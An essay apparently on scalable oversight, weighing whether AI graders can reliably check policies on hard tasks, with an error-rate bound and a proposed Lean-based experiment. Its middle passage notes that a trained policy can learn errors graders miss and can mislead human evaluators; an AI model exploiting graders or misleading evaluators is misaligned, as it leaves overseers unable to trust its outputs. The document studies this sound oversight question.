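Optimists expect graders to keep up with policies because checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this with a test in which three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems. But a grader that accepted every step would have judged correctly exactly the share of steps that were right, so the result shows only that the models beat this weak baseline.

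Sceptics reply that even a perfect record on easy tasks puts no limit on errors in hard ones. Let h be the share of hard tasks, and let e₁ and e₂ be the grader's error rates on easy and hard tasks. The overall error rate is

(1 − h)·e₁ + h·e₂.

If the grader makes no mistakes on 300 easy tasks, its error rate on easy tasks, e₁, is probably below 1%. If a fifth of the tasks are hard and nobody knows the error rate on those, e₂, the overall error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 21%. Labelling another 1,000 easy tasks would lower the upper limit only to about 20%.

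Theory does not solve this problem. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a limited number of labelled examples is enough to learn a good grader, but such guarantees apply only to new examples from the same source as the labelled ones. The paper also describes a grader that would never accept faulty reasoning, but learning one requires guaranteed correct solutions to each sampled problem, which are missing on the hardest tasks.

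The two views are partly compatible, since checking may be easier than producing on average even if graders miss the particular errors that a policy learns to make. A trained policy can also mislead human evaluators. A grader no more accurate than the policy reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

An experiment could show how far easy labels can be trusted:

1. Collect theorems at several levels of difficulty that Lean has verified, along with altered versions that Lean has shown to be false.
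2. Write ordinary-language versions of the verified proofs and have models attempt proofs of the false statements.
3. Give developers the labels for the easy levels only. They have to predict the grader's sensitivity and specificity at each harder level before anyone reveals the rest.
4. Train a policy against the grader, collect new attempts at the false statements, and repeat the predictions.

About 100 wrong proofs at each level would be enough to reveal a large drop in specificity. Optimists should expect the predictions to hold at every level, including after training, while sceptics should expect specificity to drop sharply at some level without warning at easier levels. If the predictions held for several graders and policies, it would be reasonable to rely on them for tasks slightly harder than the hardest tested, but not for much harder tasks.
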